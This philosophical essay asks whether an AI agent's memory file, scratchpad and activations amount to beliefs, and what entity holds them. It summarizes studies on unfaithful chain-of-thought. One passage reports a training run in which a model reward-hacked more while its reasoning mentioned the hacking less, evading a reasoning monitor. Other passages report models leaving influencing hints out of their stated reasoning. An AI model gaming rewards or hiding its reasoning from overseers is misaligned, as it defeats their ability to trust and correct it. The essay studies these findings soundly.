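The lines in Dana's file last from one day to the next, but her agent also writes text that it uses only during a task. While working out when she needs a taxi, it writes "Meeting at 15:00. Drive takes 25 minutes, allow 15 spare. Pick-up 14:20." If a person wrote this, we would assume they were thinking about the journey. The writing might be part of the thinking, as it is when someone does long division on paper. It might only record thinking that happens inside the model. Or the model might already have the answer and write the working for a reader, as a pupil does to get marks in an exam.

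If writing in the scratchpad is part of the agent's thinking, the line "Meeting at 15:00" could be an occurrent belief. If the scratchpad is a record of that thinking, the belief is in the model's activations and the line is evidence of it. If the model writes the line only for a reader, the line may not be good evidence of the belief.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers, who co-wrote the argument about Otto's notebook, says a system's written reasoning is at least analogous to thinking out loud, where the spoken steps feed back into the reasoning. He suggests that at best it could serve as a log of the system's thoughts, already in plain sentences, though the log would probably leave out a lot.

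### Why writing things down helps

A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, 36 in the small model Qwen3-4B. Each layer can use what the layers below it have computed for the current token and the earlier ones, so information only moves upwards. If a calculation needs more successive steps than the layers can carry out, the model can't finish it in one pass.

The model can get around this limit by writing down an intermediate result. Once it has generated "15:00", that text enters the network at the bottom layer, and all 36 layers can use it to work on the next step. With L layers and n written tokens, a chain of dependent steps can pass through up to about n × L layers instead of L.

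The scratchpad helps the model compute, but the model may use the words in a way that has little to do with their ordinary meaning. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes reasoning tokens as an "externalized computational state" and not a narrative of thought. The text has to contain only what the model needs for its next step.

*The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, by Buckner, describes an experiment in which Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained models to write rows of dots before answering. On two artificial tasks that the models couldn't solve without the dots, accuracy rose to between 94% and 100%. A row of dots contains no intermediate results, so the benefit must come from the extra computation that the network does while processing it. Writing out its reasoning could therefore improve an agent's answers even if the sentences themselves contributed nothing. Researchers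 have to change the sentences to find out whether they contribute.

### What happens when someone changes a line?

Suppose a researcher interrupts Dana's agent after it has written "Drive takes 25 minutes", changes "25" to "45", and lets the model continue. If the model then writes "Pick-up 14:00", which is 15:00 minus 45 minutes for the drive and 15 to spare, that is good evidence that it is using what the line says. If it still writes 14:20, it got the driving time from somewhere else, such as a map service's reply in the context window, or it had already worked out the pick-up time. If it writes 11:00, the change has merely disrupted its output.

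In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues ran early tests of this kind on Claude models. They cut the reasoning short, added mistakes to it or reworded it, and checked whether the final answer changed. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found that how much the reasoning affected the answer varied greatly from task to task.

A changed answer can be hard to interpret, since the researcher may only have confused the model. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, dealt with this by working out in advance what the new answer should be. They gave Qwen3-4B lists of invented facts about made-up names and asked it to follow a chain of two to six facts, writing down the result of each step. They either changed a step in the text, or left the text alone and replaced the model's activations for that step with activations from a run in which the step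 had a different result.

| What the researchers changed | Answers that switched to the predicted one |
|---|---|
| The written step | 88.2% |
| The activations for the written step | 76.9% |
| The activations at an unrelated place in the text | 11.3% |
| The activations for the original fact in the prompt | 83% |

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing the text overstates how much the model relies on its written steps. But the 76.9% could be an underestimate, because they replaced activations at only one layer at a time, so later tokens could still take in the original step from the layers below. Either way, most of the written steps affected the answer as their content would lead us to expect.

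A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, relied less on its written steps. When the researchers replaced its activations, the answer switched as predicted in 68% of problems with chains of two facts, but in only 30% with chains of six. The model had originally answered all of these problems correctly, so it often reached the right answer without depending on the written step in the expected way.

A line that passes this test does part of what an occurrent belief does, since it helps produce a conclusion that fits its content. But in the other test, changing the model's activations changed the answer while the words stayed the same. The state the model computes from the line therefore guides the next step, just as written figures help with long division only if someone reads them. The made-up names also left the model with little to draw on except the facts it had been given. For a question about the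 capital of France, it could write several lines of reasoning and still take the answer from its training.

### When does the answer come before the reasoning?

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for cases like this by tracking how early a model settles on an answer. They trained a probe to predict the model's final choice from its activations partway through the reasoning. At the same points, they interrupted the model and made it answer, and they asked another language model whether the text so far indicated an answer.

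On a broad test of mostly factual questions, the probe could often identify DeepSeek-R1's final answer near the start of the reasoning, long before it was clear from the text. On graduate-level science questions, the probe began close to chance and improved along with the text-reading model. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the two gained accuracy as the reasoning went on. A score of zero means that they improved at the same rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on the factual questions and 0.012 on the science questions. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B scored 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions its text lagged somewhat behind its activations.

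Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when a model has become confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were undecided. If the model believes anything at that point, the belief is in its activations, and the scratchpad misrepresents it. Not all expressions of doubt are performative, however. The model backtracked or had a sudden realisation almost only in responses where the probe's estimate also shifted a lot, although these passages and the shifts didn't reliably coincide.

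Even when a model needs its reasoning, it may not need all of it. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off models' reasoning after each sentence and had the models answer. They left out cases where the model could give the right answer without reasoning. The model's confidence in its final answer usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the *commitment boundary*. This sentence typically came 13% to 23% of the way through the reasoning for Google's Gemma 4, and 43% to 68% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. After it, the models often questioned and rechecked an answer that no longer changed.

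Scalena and colleagues then changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics and measured how often the model kept its original answer.

| Share of numbers altered | Altered up to the boundary | Altered after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

They call the text after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning it has little or no effect on the answer. That is a little too strong, since altering half the numbers in it changed 28% of the answers. The comparison also favours their view, because the model could still use the correct earlier working when they altered the later text, but when they altered the earlier text, they removed everything after the boundary.

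Before the boundary, the model was sometimes confident of a different answer for a while, then dropped it. That earlier answer is a better candidate for an occurrent belief than the rechecking at the end, because the model would have acted on it if stopped there, and further reasoning changed it. But a line of reasoning can also state something only to work out what would follow. For example, "Suppose the meeting is at ten" does not express a belief that the meeting is at ten, even if the next three lines depend on it.

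A reader can't easily tell from the wording which lines matter. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of a step as its *advantage*,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where s is the text so far and a is the next step. V(s) is the probability that the model will reach its original final answer from s, and Q(s, a) is that probability once it has written a. To estimate both, they had the model continue 50 times from each point. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and the probability didn't change. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of one point, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%. The two sentences look equally important. Other language models, when asked to pick out the important steps from the text, did better than a simple baseline but far worse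 than they could have done if the text had made the steps' importance clear.

Few steps had a large advantage, though responses to the hardest competition problems almost always contained at least one. A step can affect the answer and still have a small advantage. Almost any continuation of Dana's agent's reasoning would state the driving time, so writing "Drive takes 25 minutes" barely changes the probability of answering 14:20. The step's advantage is close to zero even though the pick-up time depends on it. The low scores in this study are therefore compatible with Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's finding that most written steps affect the answer.

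Du and colleagues also found that better-performing models had a high chance of success from the first step on more problems, and they describe such problems as "effectively solved before the response begins". But V(s) is the chance of success when the model goes on to reason, so a high value at the start shows that the model will reliably find the answer, not that it has already found it.

### What the reasoning leaves out

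Other experiments test whether what influenced an answer appears in the written reasoning. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues put misleading cues into prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers but didn't appear in the reasoning, which justified the answers on other grounds.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied this method to models trained to reason at length before answering. The researchers added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. They looked at the cases where a hint had changed the answer and calculated

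disclosure rate = (changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all changed answers).

Young reports that the rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that acknowledged it, so the models weren't omitting it to save space. When further training rewarded models for exploiting hints, the models used them more often but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

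Young repeated the test on twelve open models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Hints that exploited the models' tendency to stay consistent had the lowest rate, 35.5% across all models. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' scratchpad reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. The exact rates depend on how the responses are classified. When Young classified the same responses by three methods, the overall results differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points.

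People also give bad accounts of why they did things, which psychologists call *confabulation* when the person sincerely invents a reason. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were in fact identical. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it had mattered. Their bad accounts of the choice are no reason to conclude that they had no beliefs about the stockings.

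The shoppers explained their choice after making it, so the explanation can't have caused it. A model writes its reasoning before its answer, and the reasoning then becomes part of the input. A hint that the answer is B might lead the model to write an argument for B, and the argument might then lead it to answer "B". The reasoning would help produce the answer without mentioning the hint. Low disclosure rates therefore show that the scratchpad is a poor record of *why* the model reaches its answers, but not that its lines have no effect. A belief also doesn't have to include its own history, since Sydney may believe that there is beer in the fridge long after forgetting who told her.

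The low rates count more heavily against the idea that a model's reasoning gives it insight into itself. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) compares hidden reasoning with the inner monologue that people report when they reflect on their own thoughts and beliefs. If the comparison holds, models' introspection often misses what influenced them, as the shoppers' did.

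Training can also make the scratchpad a worse record of the agent's thinking. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for *reward hacking* also applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without properly doing the task.

During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Cheng (2026) quotes these figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* and adds that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, still outscores all current models on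 a test of how well models can control what they write in their reasoning.

If the sentences about a shortcut had led the model to take it, removing them should have made shortcuts rarer. Shortcuts became more common, so something else must have been guiding the model in those cases, presumably its activations or a plan written in less revealing words. This is the best evidence that a model can act on information it doesn't put in its scratchpad. An agent may therefore have a belief that doesn't appear in its scratchpad, if agents have beliefs at all.

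### Can an agent keep a secret between turns?

Many chat systems delete a model's reasoning once it has replied. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Parviz and colleagues, 2026) studied how this affects an agent that has to keep something in mind. In hangman, one player secretly chooses a word and the other guesses letters. A model can pick a word in its hidden reasoning and reply "I've thought of a word". On the next turn, its context window contains only the public conversation, which doesn't include the word.

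In January 2026, Baldelli and colleagues published a proof that no agent in this position can guarantee both secrecy and consistency. Let H be the public conversation so far and x the player's latest message. The agent draws its reply y from a probability distribution that depends only on these:

y ~ π(· | H, x).

Suppose the board shows "_ A _ E", which fits both CAKE and GAME, and the player guesses M. The agent must reply that there is no M if the secret word is CAKE, and put an M in the third space if it is GAME. But H and x are the same in both cases, so the agent gives each reply with the same probability whichever word it chose, and it can't be certain of giving the right reply in both cases. The agent could avoid this problem by revealing enough to settle the word, but then it would no longer be secret.

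The proof assumes that the agent could have chosen either word. An agent whose weights made it play CAKE in every game could answer consistently without announcing the word. The proof therefore rules out carrying a *new* private choice from one turn to the next, but not using the same word in every game.

To test real agents, Baldelli and colleagues had a simple program guess letters for four turns. They then split the conversation into several copies. In one, they asked the agent to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the word was a particular candidate that fitted the board. One candidate was the word the agent had revealed. An agent passed a game if it had kept the word secret until the split, confirmed the revealed word and rejected the other candidates. The table gives the percentage of 50 games that each agent passed.

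| What the agent could use | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public conversation | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Public conversation and Mem0, a memory system | 2 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| All its earlier reasoning | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Private notes that the model chose when to update | 50 | 72 | 12 | 78 |
| Private notes that the scaffold had it update every turn | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |

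Baldelli and colleagues call the private notes a *private working memory*. This is a block of text, usually under 100 tokens, that the scaffold puts into the context window on every turn and never shows the user. Keeping all the earlier reasoning worked about as well but took roughly ten times as much text. Mem0 didn't help because it saves facts from the public conversation, where the secret had never appeared.

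Notes were not always enough. In a second game, the agent played a patient with a secret illness while the program asked about symptoms. With notes updated every turn, GPT-OSS 120B passed 96% of these games but Qwen3 32B passed 18%, largely because it tended to reveal the illness.

Without notes, GPT-OSS 120B often went along with whichever word the questioner suggested. A person who did this would be lying or have forgotten the word. The model no longer had a word to forget, and "I've thought of a word" was true of its reasoning for one turn at most. The low scores also suggest that models don't usually solve the problem by having a favourite word.

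With private notes, by contrast, the agent's chosen word stays fixed even while the player is deciding on a letter and the model isn't running. A standing belief needs at least this persistence, but it also needs a good deal more, because an ordinary hangman program stores its word in a variable and would play every game consistently without believing anything.

Dana's agent isn't hiding anything, but it can lose a conclusion in the same way. Suppose that on Monday it works out in its scratchpad that she will have to leave lunch early on Tuesday, but it doesn't tell her or write this in its file. Overnight, no part of the agent holds the conclusion, though the facts it reasoned from may remain in the conversation, and the model might draw the same conclusion from them on Tuesday.

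### Inner speech

Buckner proposes a different view of what the scratchpad does. He doubts that a language model is a thinking agent by itself. He suggests using it within a larger system that has its own perception, memory and control, where the model would supply *inner speech*, the silent talking to oneself that most people report.

He takes the idea from the developmental psychologist Lev Vygotsky. Small children often talk to themselves while they play. Jean Piaget thought this was immature conversation that children grow out of, but Vygotsky thought it helps them solve problems and eventually becomes silent. A child learning to tie her shoes may recite a rhyme about rabbit ears. The rhyme reminds her of the order of the steps and directs her attention to the right part of the lace, while she relies on other abilities to move her fingers.

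Adults seem to rely on inner speech too. In one experiment, people had to get their bearings by combining a room's shape with other information, such as the colour of a wall. They did worse while repeating unrelated sentences, presumably because this occupied their inner speech.

Buckner's clearest example of an artificial counterpart is Inner Monologue, a Google robot system. One component describes the scene in English, another reports whether the last action succeeded, and a language model reads both and writes the next step. When researchers made a block too heavy to lift and told the system so, the model proposed finding a lighter one. Another system, Tree of Thoughts, has GPT-4 write several possible next steps, evaluate them and continue from the best. It solved 74% of a set of puzzles that require combining four numbers to make 24, while GPT-4 alone solved 7.3%.

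In these systems, English sentences coordinate different parts, as inner speech may do in people. Dana's agent fits the proposal less well. Its scaffold can carry out a command but doesn't understand the reasoning, so the model both writes the inner speech and is the only part that can make sense of it. Buckner leaves open whether the other parts of such systems will ever understand the text well enough. He suggests that if they don't, artificial inner speech may need further components to check and direct it before it counts as reasoning.

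Even in people, inner speech is probably only one way of thinking. Some people report having almost none. In a study Buckner cites, they did worse at judging rhymes and remembering words, but had no significant trouble switching between tasks or learning abstract categories. They presumably have as many beliefs as anyone else. People who do talk to themselves also say plenty that they don't believe, as when someone rehearses an excuse. So even if the scratchpad is the agent's inner speech, "Meeting at 15:00" expresses a belief only if the rest of the agent treats it as true, for example by booking the taxi for 14:20 and by dropping the line if Dana says the meeting has moved again.

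## Does behaving like a believer suffice, and who would the believer be?

If Dana's agent books the taxi for 14:20, tells her that the meeting is at three and drops the line when the meeting moves again, it treats the line as true. On some theories, believing the line is just treating it as true in these ways. A philosopher who accepts such a theory doesn't have to decide whether the belief is in the file, the scratchpad or the model's activations. But she still has to decide what has the belief, because the same booking could count as the behaviour of a model, a conversation or a whole agent.

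### Dispositions to act

Robert Stalnaker's account, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote, defines belief and desire together. Someone believes that P if she tends to act in ways that would get her what she wants in a world where P and her other beliefs are true. She desires that P if she tends to act in ways that would bring about P in a world where her beliefs are true. Ordering a taxi for 14:20 would get Dana to her meeting on time if it were at three, but hours late if it were at ten.

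Because belief and desire are defined in terms of each other, one action can't settle what an agent believes. The 14:20 taxi would also make sense if the agent believed that the meeting was at four and wanted Dana to be an hour early. The agent's answer to a colleague who asks when the meeting starts would help rule this out. A dispositionalist therefore has to ask whether one set of beliefs and desires fits everything the agent would do.

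Ruth Barcan Marcus held that a person believes something if, given their desires, needs and circumstances, they are disposed to act as if it were so. In her account, what a person believes is a possible state of affairs, not a sentence. Her account therefore needs no separate explanation for a belief that the agent never stored, such as that the meeting is not at midnight.

An agent that passes Fodor's test should pass this one too, but the two theories can still disagree about which beliefs it has. On Tuesday morning, Dana's agent would order a taxi for 14:20 if she mentioned "the budget meeting" and for 9:20 if she mentioned "the finance thing". The file gives the meeting time as three o'clock, but no single meeting time fits both dispositions. Stalnaker allowed that a person, too, may be in separate belief states that guide different kinds of action, as David Lewis was with his three beliefs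 about Princeton.

These accounts require little for belief. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that on Stalnaker's or Marcus's theory, even a simple program that learns from rewards could have beliefs, if it responded to changes around it in ways that promoted its goals. According to OwnYourAI, Bradley largely sets such theories aside because they make the question nearly trivial, and he doubts that such thin mental states could matter to wellbeing. The theories may still be right even if they make the question easy to answer. But if a program that learns its way through a maze has beliefs, Dana's agent would have them even without a memory store or a language model.

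Schwitzgebel's theory is more demanding because it includes dispositions to behave, to reason and to have conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised when the meeting room is empty. Something that matches only part of this profile is a borderline believer, as a man with thinning hair is a borderline case of baldness. On this view, an agent without conscious experience can be at most a borderline believer, however closely its behaviour matches a believer's. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini question whether the conscious experiences are needed, since dispositions to reason already answer the main objections to defining belief by outward behaviour alone.

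There would be borderline cases even if belief didn't require conscious experience. Suppose an assistant can report that its user has broken his leg, but still plans a week of cycling for him. It has some of the dispositions of someone who believes the user can't cycle, and lacks others. Dispositionalists need not say whether the assistant has that belief, because on their view there is no further fact about what it believes once they have listed what it would and wouldn't do.

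### Making sense of behaviour

Davidson imagined an interpreter who at first knows neither what a speaker's words mean nor what the speaker believes. She has to work out both together, because someone who says "It's raining" in bright sunshine may have a false belief or may mean something else by the words. Davidson held that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about a speaker's beliefs is "all there is to learn".

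This approach suits agents whose notes don't mean what they seem to. The modified BabyAGI, for example, stored the opposite of each task. An interpreter watching it would see "Do not write a poem" on its list just before it wrote a poem, and would take the sentence as a plan to write one. She would need to know only how the words fit with what the agent does, not what they mean in English.

Dennett wrote that any system whose behaviour we can predict well by treating it as rational is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". He called this way of predicting the *intentional stance*. The alternatives are the *physical stance*, which uses the laws of physics, and the *design stance*, which uses knowledge of how something is built to work. A programmer with Smallville's code could use the design stance to predict when the scaffold will search Isabella's memories. Assuming that she wants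 guests at her party is a much easier way to predict what she will talk about with a customer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that little else connects her many conversations that day.

They borrow a distinction from the philosopher William Child. Under *pure* interpretationism, anything we can interpret as having beliefs has them, which might include a thermometer. *Supplemented* interpretationism adds a further condition. Dennett's condition is that the intentional stance must work better than the physical and design stances, which rules out thermometers and perhaps earthworms.

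*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that people's ordinary practice of attributing beliefs, desires and knowledge to language models is some reason to think the models have such states, though further evidence could show otherwise. The argument applies only if these states are metaphysically undemanding, as dispositionalists and interpretationists think. The paper calls for more caution about consciousness.

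Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, says the systems we talk to have *quasi-beliefs* and *quasi-desires*. A system has a quasi-belief that P if its behaviour is interpretable as that of something that believes P. This definition uses the interpretationist's test for belief to pick out a state, but leaves open whether that state is belief. Dana's agent has a quasi-belief that the meeting is at three, and an agent that behaved the same way but ran on a giant lookup table would have it too. An interpretationist will say that suitably rich quasi-beliefs are beliefs. A representationalist can accept that the agent has quasi-beliefs and then ask what produces the behaviour.

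Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that philosophers must eventually decide whether a model has a real belief or only a quasi-belief. The term "quasi-belief" does postpone that question, but it also lets researchers measure how well an interpretation predicts a model's behaviour before anyone has agreed on what belief is.

### One number behind sixteen answers

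Someone who thinks rain is 70% likely will probably take an umbrella, turn down a picnic and bet on rain at good odds, and that one degree of belief explains all three choices. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether language models' answers fit together in this way. They inferred a single number from some of a model's answers about a case and used it to predict the others.

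They chose three domains, each with an unknown fact that was either true or false.

| Domain | What the model read | What it had to judge | One of the decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Clinical and demographic data on a patient from a US health survey | Whether the patient had chronic kidney disease | Whether to test the patient |
| Werewolf, a game of hidden roles | The record of a game as seen by a player who isn't the werewolf | Whether a certain player was the werewolf | Whether to vote that player out |
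| Social science | Descriptions of two conditions in a survey experiment | Whether the first condition produced the higher average result | Which condition to prioritise in a follow-up |

Each domain had 500 cases, and each case had 16 prompts. One prompt asked for a probability, two asked the model to choose among five graded options, and thirteen asked for a yes-or-no decision. Twelve of those thirteen prompts covered four choices, each presented in three forms. The first form told the model to act if the probability was above a threshold. The second offered a bet that gained r points if the event occurred and lost one point if it didn't. The third treated missing a real case as r times as bad as a false alarm.

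These forms are equivalent for anyone who wants the best result on average. If z is the probability of the event, the average gain from the bet is

zr − (1 − z),

which is positive when z is greater than 1/(r + 1). A bet with r = 2 is therefore worth taking above a probability of one third, so it matches a threshold of 33.3%. Smolin and Wilder also used r = 4, 9 and 19, which match thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

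They assumed that each case had one hidden number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. If pⱼ is the probability that the model answers yes to decision j, then

log[pⱼ / (1 − pⱼ)] = αⱼ + βⱼ · log[z / (1 − z)], with βⱼ > 0.

αⱼ and βⱼ together determine how high z has to be before the model tends to say yes, and βⱼ determines how sharply its answers change around that point. Because βⱼ is positive, a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. The test depends on restrictions like this, because a flexible enough formula could encode any behaviour in a single number. Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β from one set of cases. For new cases, they inferred z from the model's probability judgements and used it to predict the model's decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the judgements.

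They measured success with the *concordance index*, the share of comparisons in which the predictions put the answers in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. The most capable of the nine models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95 in all three domains, and z accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Less capable models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number or making the formula more flexible did not detectably improve the results.

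Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to two domains and tested it on the third, and did the same with the three forms of a decision. For the strongest models, predictions stayed accurate in both tests. These models also acted close to the thresholds in their instructions, while weaker models often needed a higher probability to say yes when the choice was a bet. For the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive success that came from using all the other answers.

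This is strong evidence that capable models have quasi-beliefs about such cases. It is less clear how far it should persuade someone who doubts that quasi-beliefs are beliefs, and Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept all their results. A small program that calculated a patient's risk of kidney disease and compared it with a threshold would do perfectly in the medical domain. Wilder writes elsewhere that a believer's behaviour must be predictable *as* that of a more or less rational agent, not just predictable. The program meets even that condition on its one subject. But we can predict what it will do without taking the intentional stance, and it can't do other tasks, such as playing Werewolf.

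### What a test of memory would need

Smolin and Wilder's models made single-shot decisions, with the whole case in the context window each time. The results therefore show that a model draws consistent conclusions from the text it is given, but they don't show that anything like a belief lasts from one task to the next. Smolin and Wilder leave other kinds of task to future work.

A comparable test of Dana's agent could begin on Monday with a message suggesting, but not stating, that the budget meeting has moved. The agent would write whatever notes it chose, and the session would end. On Tuesday, researchers would make sixteen copies of the agent with the same file and give each a different task. One would estimate the probability that the meeting was still at ten, another would book a taxi, and another would answer an invitation for half past nine. Using a single agent for all sixteen tasks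 would spoil the test, because once it had booked a taxi, the booking would be evidence about the meeting time.

Some of the tasks should describe the meeting in unusual words or not mention it. If the agent's search finds the note for some tasks and misses it for others, one number will predict its behaviour badly, and two may do much better. That would suggest that the agent has separate quasi-beliefs for different situations. A second number didn't help in Smolin and Wilder's study, but their models never had to search for the evidence.

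The researchers could then send every copy a message confirming the old time. If the agent has a lasting quasi-belief, its behaviour should shift on all sixteen tasks and should stay the same overnight if nothing relevant happens. They should also delete the note from another set of copies. If those copies behave just as coherently, the note isn't responsible for the coherence, and the agent may be getting the time from the calendar.

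### Which thing has the belief?

Even if an agent passed this test, it would still be unclear what z describes. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, call this the *individuation problem* and note that it arises even for people who treat a model's mental states as a useful fiction. They describe five conditions that Chalmers places on whatever we are talking to when we use a chatbot. It must process what we write and produce the replies. It must last through the conversation. Its apparent beliefs and desires must be coherent, and they must be the ones we attribute to it. Finally, it must be a single, unified system.

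Chalmers rejects the obvious candidate, the language model. A model in his sense is an abstract function defined by its weights, so it need not be running anywhere and doesn't change during a conversation. It also behaves very differently in different contexts. *Still “Talking About Large Language Models”* (2024) gives another reason for doubt. The idea of belief is tied to behaviour, but a bare model does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system, such as a chatbot.

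A second candidate is the *physical instance*, the hardware running the model. But a server in New York may compute one reply and a server in Texas the next, and one chip may process many conversations at once. A *virtual instance* is the model as it runs on one conversation, whatever the hardware. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* repeats Chalmers's comparison with an online shopping cart, which is one cart for the customer even though machines around the world maintain it.

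Some services switch between models during a conversation, for instance from a fast model to one that reasons at length. Each switch would begin a new virtual instance. Chalmers therefore prefers the *thread*, a series of virtual instances in which each continues the conversation from the one before.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects all these candidates. He argues that each step in a conversation is a separate event, connected to the others by little more than the transcript, so it is an illusion that someone is there throughout. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention provides much richer connections. As a model processes each token, it stores lists of numbers that later tokens can draw on. In Llama 3 70B, the 101st token draws on 100 earlier positions through 8 sets of connections in each of 80 layers, for a total of 64,000 links, each carrying 128 numbers. Beckmann and Butlin take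 this as a reason to prefer the virtual instance to the thread, because a different model that takes over the conversation can't use those numbers and has to start again from the text.

These links are a weaker answer to Birch than their number suggests, because the transcript and the weights together determine their contents. If a server lost the stored numbers, the same model could recompute them from the text. The links also don't connect Monday with Tuesday in Dana's agent, where only the file stores the meeting time overnight. If the believer is the virtual instance, it ceased to exist when Monday's session ended, and a new one read the line on Tuesday. The file would then be like a letter from one believer to the next, and nothing would have had a standing belief about the meeting between the sessions.

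Smolin and Wilder ran an experiment that helps to separate a model from its instances. They gave Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 thirty cases from each domain. Each model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning about each case without being told to settle on a number. The researchers then sampled five probability estimates from each piece and calculated

ICC = (variance between pieces of reasoning) / (total variance among estimates for the same case).

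This *intraclass correlation* was typically about 0.5, so roughly half the variation depended on which piece of reasoning the model had written. Two instances of one model can reach different quasi-beliefs about the same patient because they reasoned differently. The figure leaves out anything that all the estimates for a case have in common, so it doesn't show that half of a quasi-belief comes from the model and half from the instance. Answers from one piece of reasoning still helped predict decisions that followed another, though usually less well than answers from the same piece.

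Who the believer is may therefore depend on the belief. Every instance of a model draws on the same training about Paris, so a belief about Paris could belong to the model. A conclusion that one instance reaches while reasoning about a patient belongs at most to that instance, unless something stores it and passes it on.

### Could the believer be a character?

People talking to a chatbot usually think they are talking to an assistant with a certain manner and aims, not to a network or a server. Keeling and Street (2026) argue in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* that this *character* may be what has the beliefs.

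They start with two people, Roberta and Callum, playing a queen and a bard in Dungeons & Dragons. Callum can predict the queen's next move from her desire to keep order at court, or just as well from Roberta's wish to keep the game going and her ideas about how the queen would behave. The second explanation also covers the moments when Roberta drops the role to argue about the rules. Roberta's and Callum's minds are enough to explain everything that happens, so there is no reason to add separate minds for the queen and the bard.

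A chatbot's character would lack a mind for the same reason if the model behind it were a mind like Roberta's. Keeling and Street deny that the model is such a mind. Several models may produce one character's lines, and evidence they cite suggests that outside conversations, a chatbot's model produces text that makes little psychological sense. They also deny that the character exists only in the user's imagination, the way Wilson does in the film *Cast Away*. Wilson is a volleyball that a castaway named Chuck befriends. If Chuck's brother joined him on the island and the two disagreed about Wilson's opinions, nothing the ball did could show who was right. But two users who disagree about whether a chatbot will refuse a request can settle it by making the request.

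Keeling and Street conclude that, if interpretationism is correct, the character plausibly has a mind of its own. The weakest step in their argument is the denial that the model could be what plays the character. Smolin and Wilder found that separate runs of a model tend to have similar quasi-beliefs, which suggests some stable psychology behind the conversations. But those runs presumably all used the same default assistant character, so that psychology could equally be the character's.

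Beckmann and Butlin think that personas have a basis inside the network. Researchers have found directions in models' activations that correspond to character traits. Further training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can give a model a malicious persona that appears in unrelated conversations. Beckmann and Butlin therefore add two candidates to the list: a persona within one virtual instance and a persona that a model has across many conversations.

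### The same file in a different model

Suppose the company behind Dana's agent replaces its language model on Monday night with one from another developer but leaves the memory file unchanged. On Tuesday the new model reads the line about the meeting, and the agent books the taxi for 14:20. Whether Tuesday's believer is the same as Monday's depends on which candidate is the believer.

| Candidate | Is it the same believer on Tuesday? |
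|---|---|
| Model | No, and neither model has the time of the meeting in its weights |
| Physical instance | Only if the new model happens to run on the same machines |
| Virtual instance | No, but a new session would have brought a new one anyway |
| Thread | Only if retrieving one line counts as taking over Monday's conversation |
| Character | Yes, if the new model gives the assistant much the same manner and aims |
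| Persona of one model | No, because the persona depends on that model's activations |
| Model, scaffold and store together | Yes, if an agent can survive the replacement of its model |

Keeling and Street compare a character to the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, a role that several men fill in turn. On their view, the company has recast the part. This accounts well for the assistant's manner but less well for its knowledge of the meeting, because they locate a character in the conversation that produces it, and Dana's conversation on Monday is over. For the character to know about the meeting on Tuesday, the file must count as part of what sustains it, which brings the character close to being the whole agent.

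If the believer is the whole agent, it is unclear whether it survives a change of model. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare the model to a person's cerebral cortex, and few people would expect someone to survive having their cortex replaced. But the agent keeps its records, tools and duties, and a company can change the model without anyone setting up a new assistant. Perhaps there is no definite answer about whether it is the same agent, as there may be none about a club that has replaced most of its members and its rules.

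Monday's virtual instance received Dana's message, but a different one booked the taxi on Tuesday. If we explain the booking by a belief the agent formed on Monday that the meeting was at three, the believer must have existed on both days. The most natural candidate is the model, scaffold and store together, even when nobody has changed the model.

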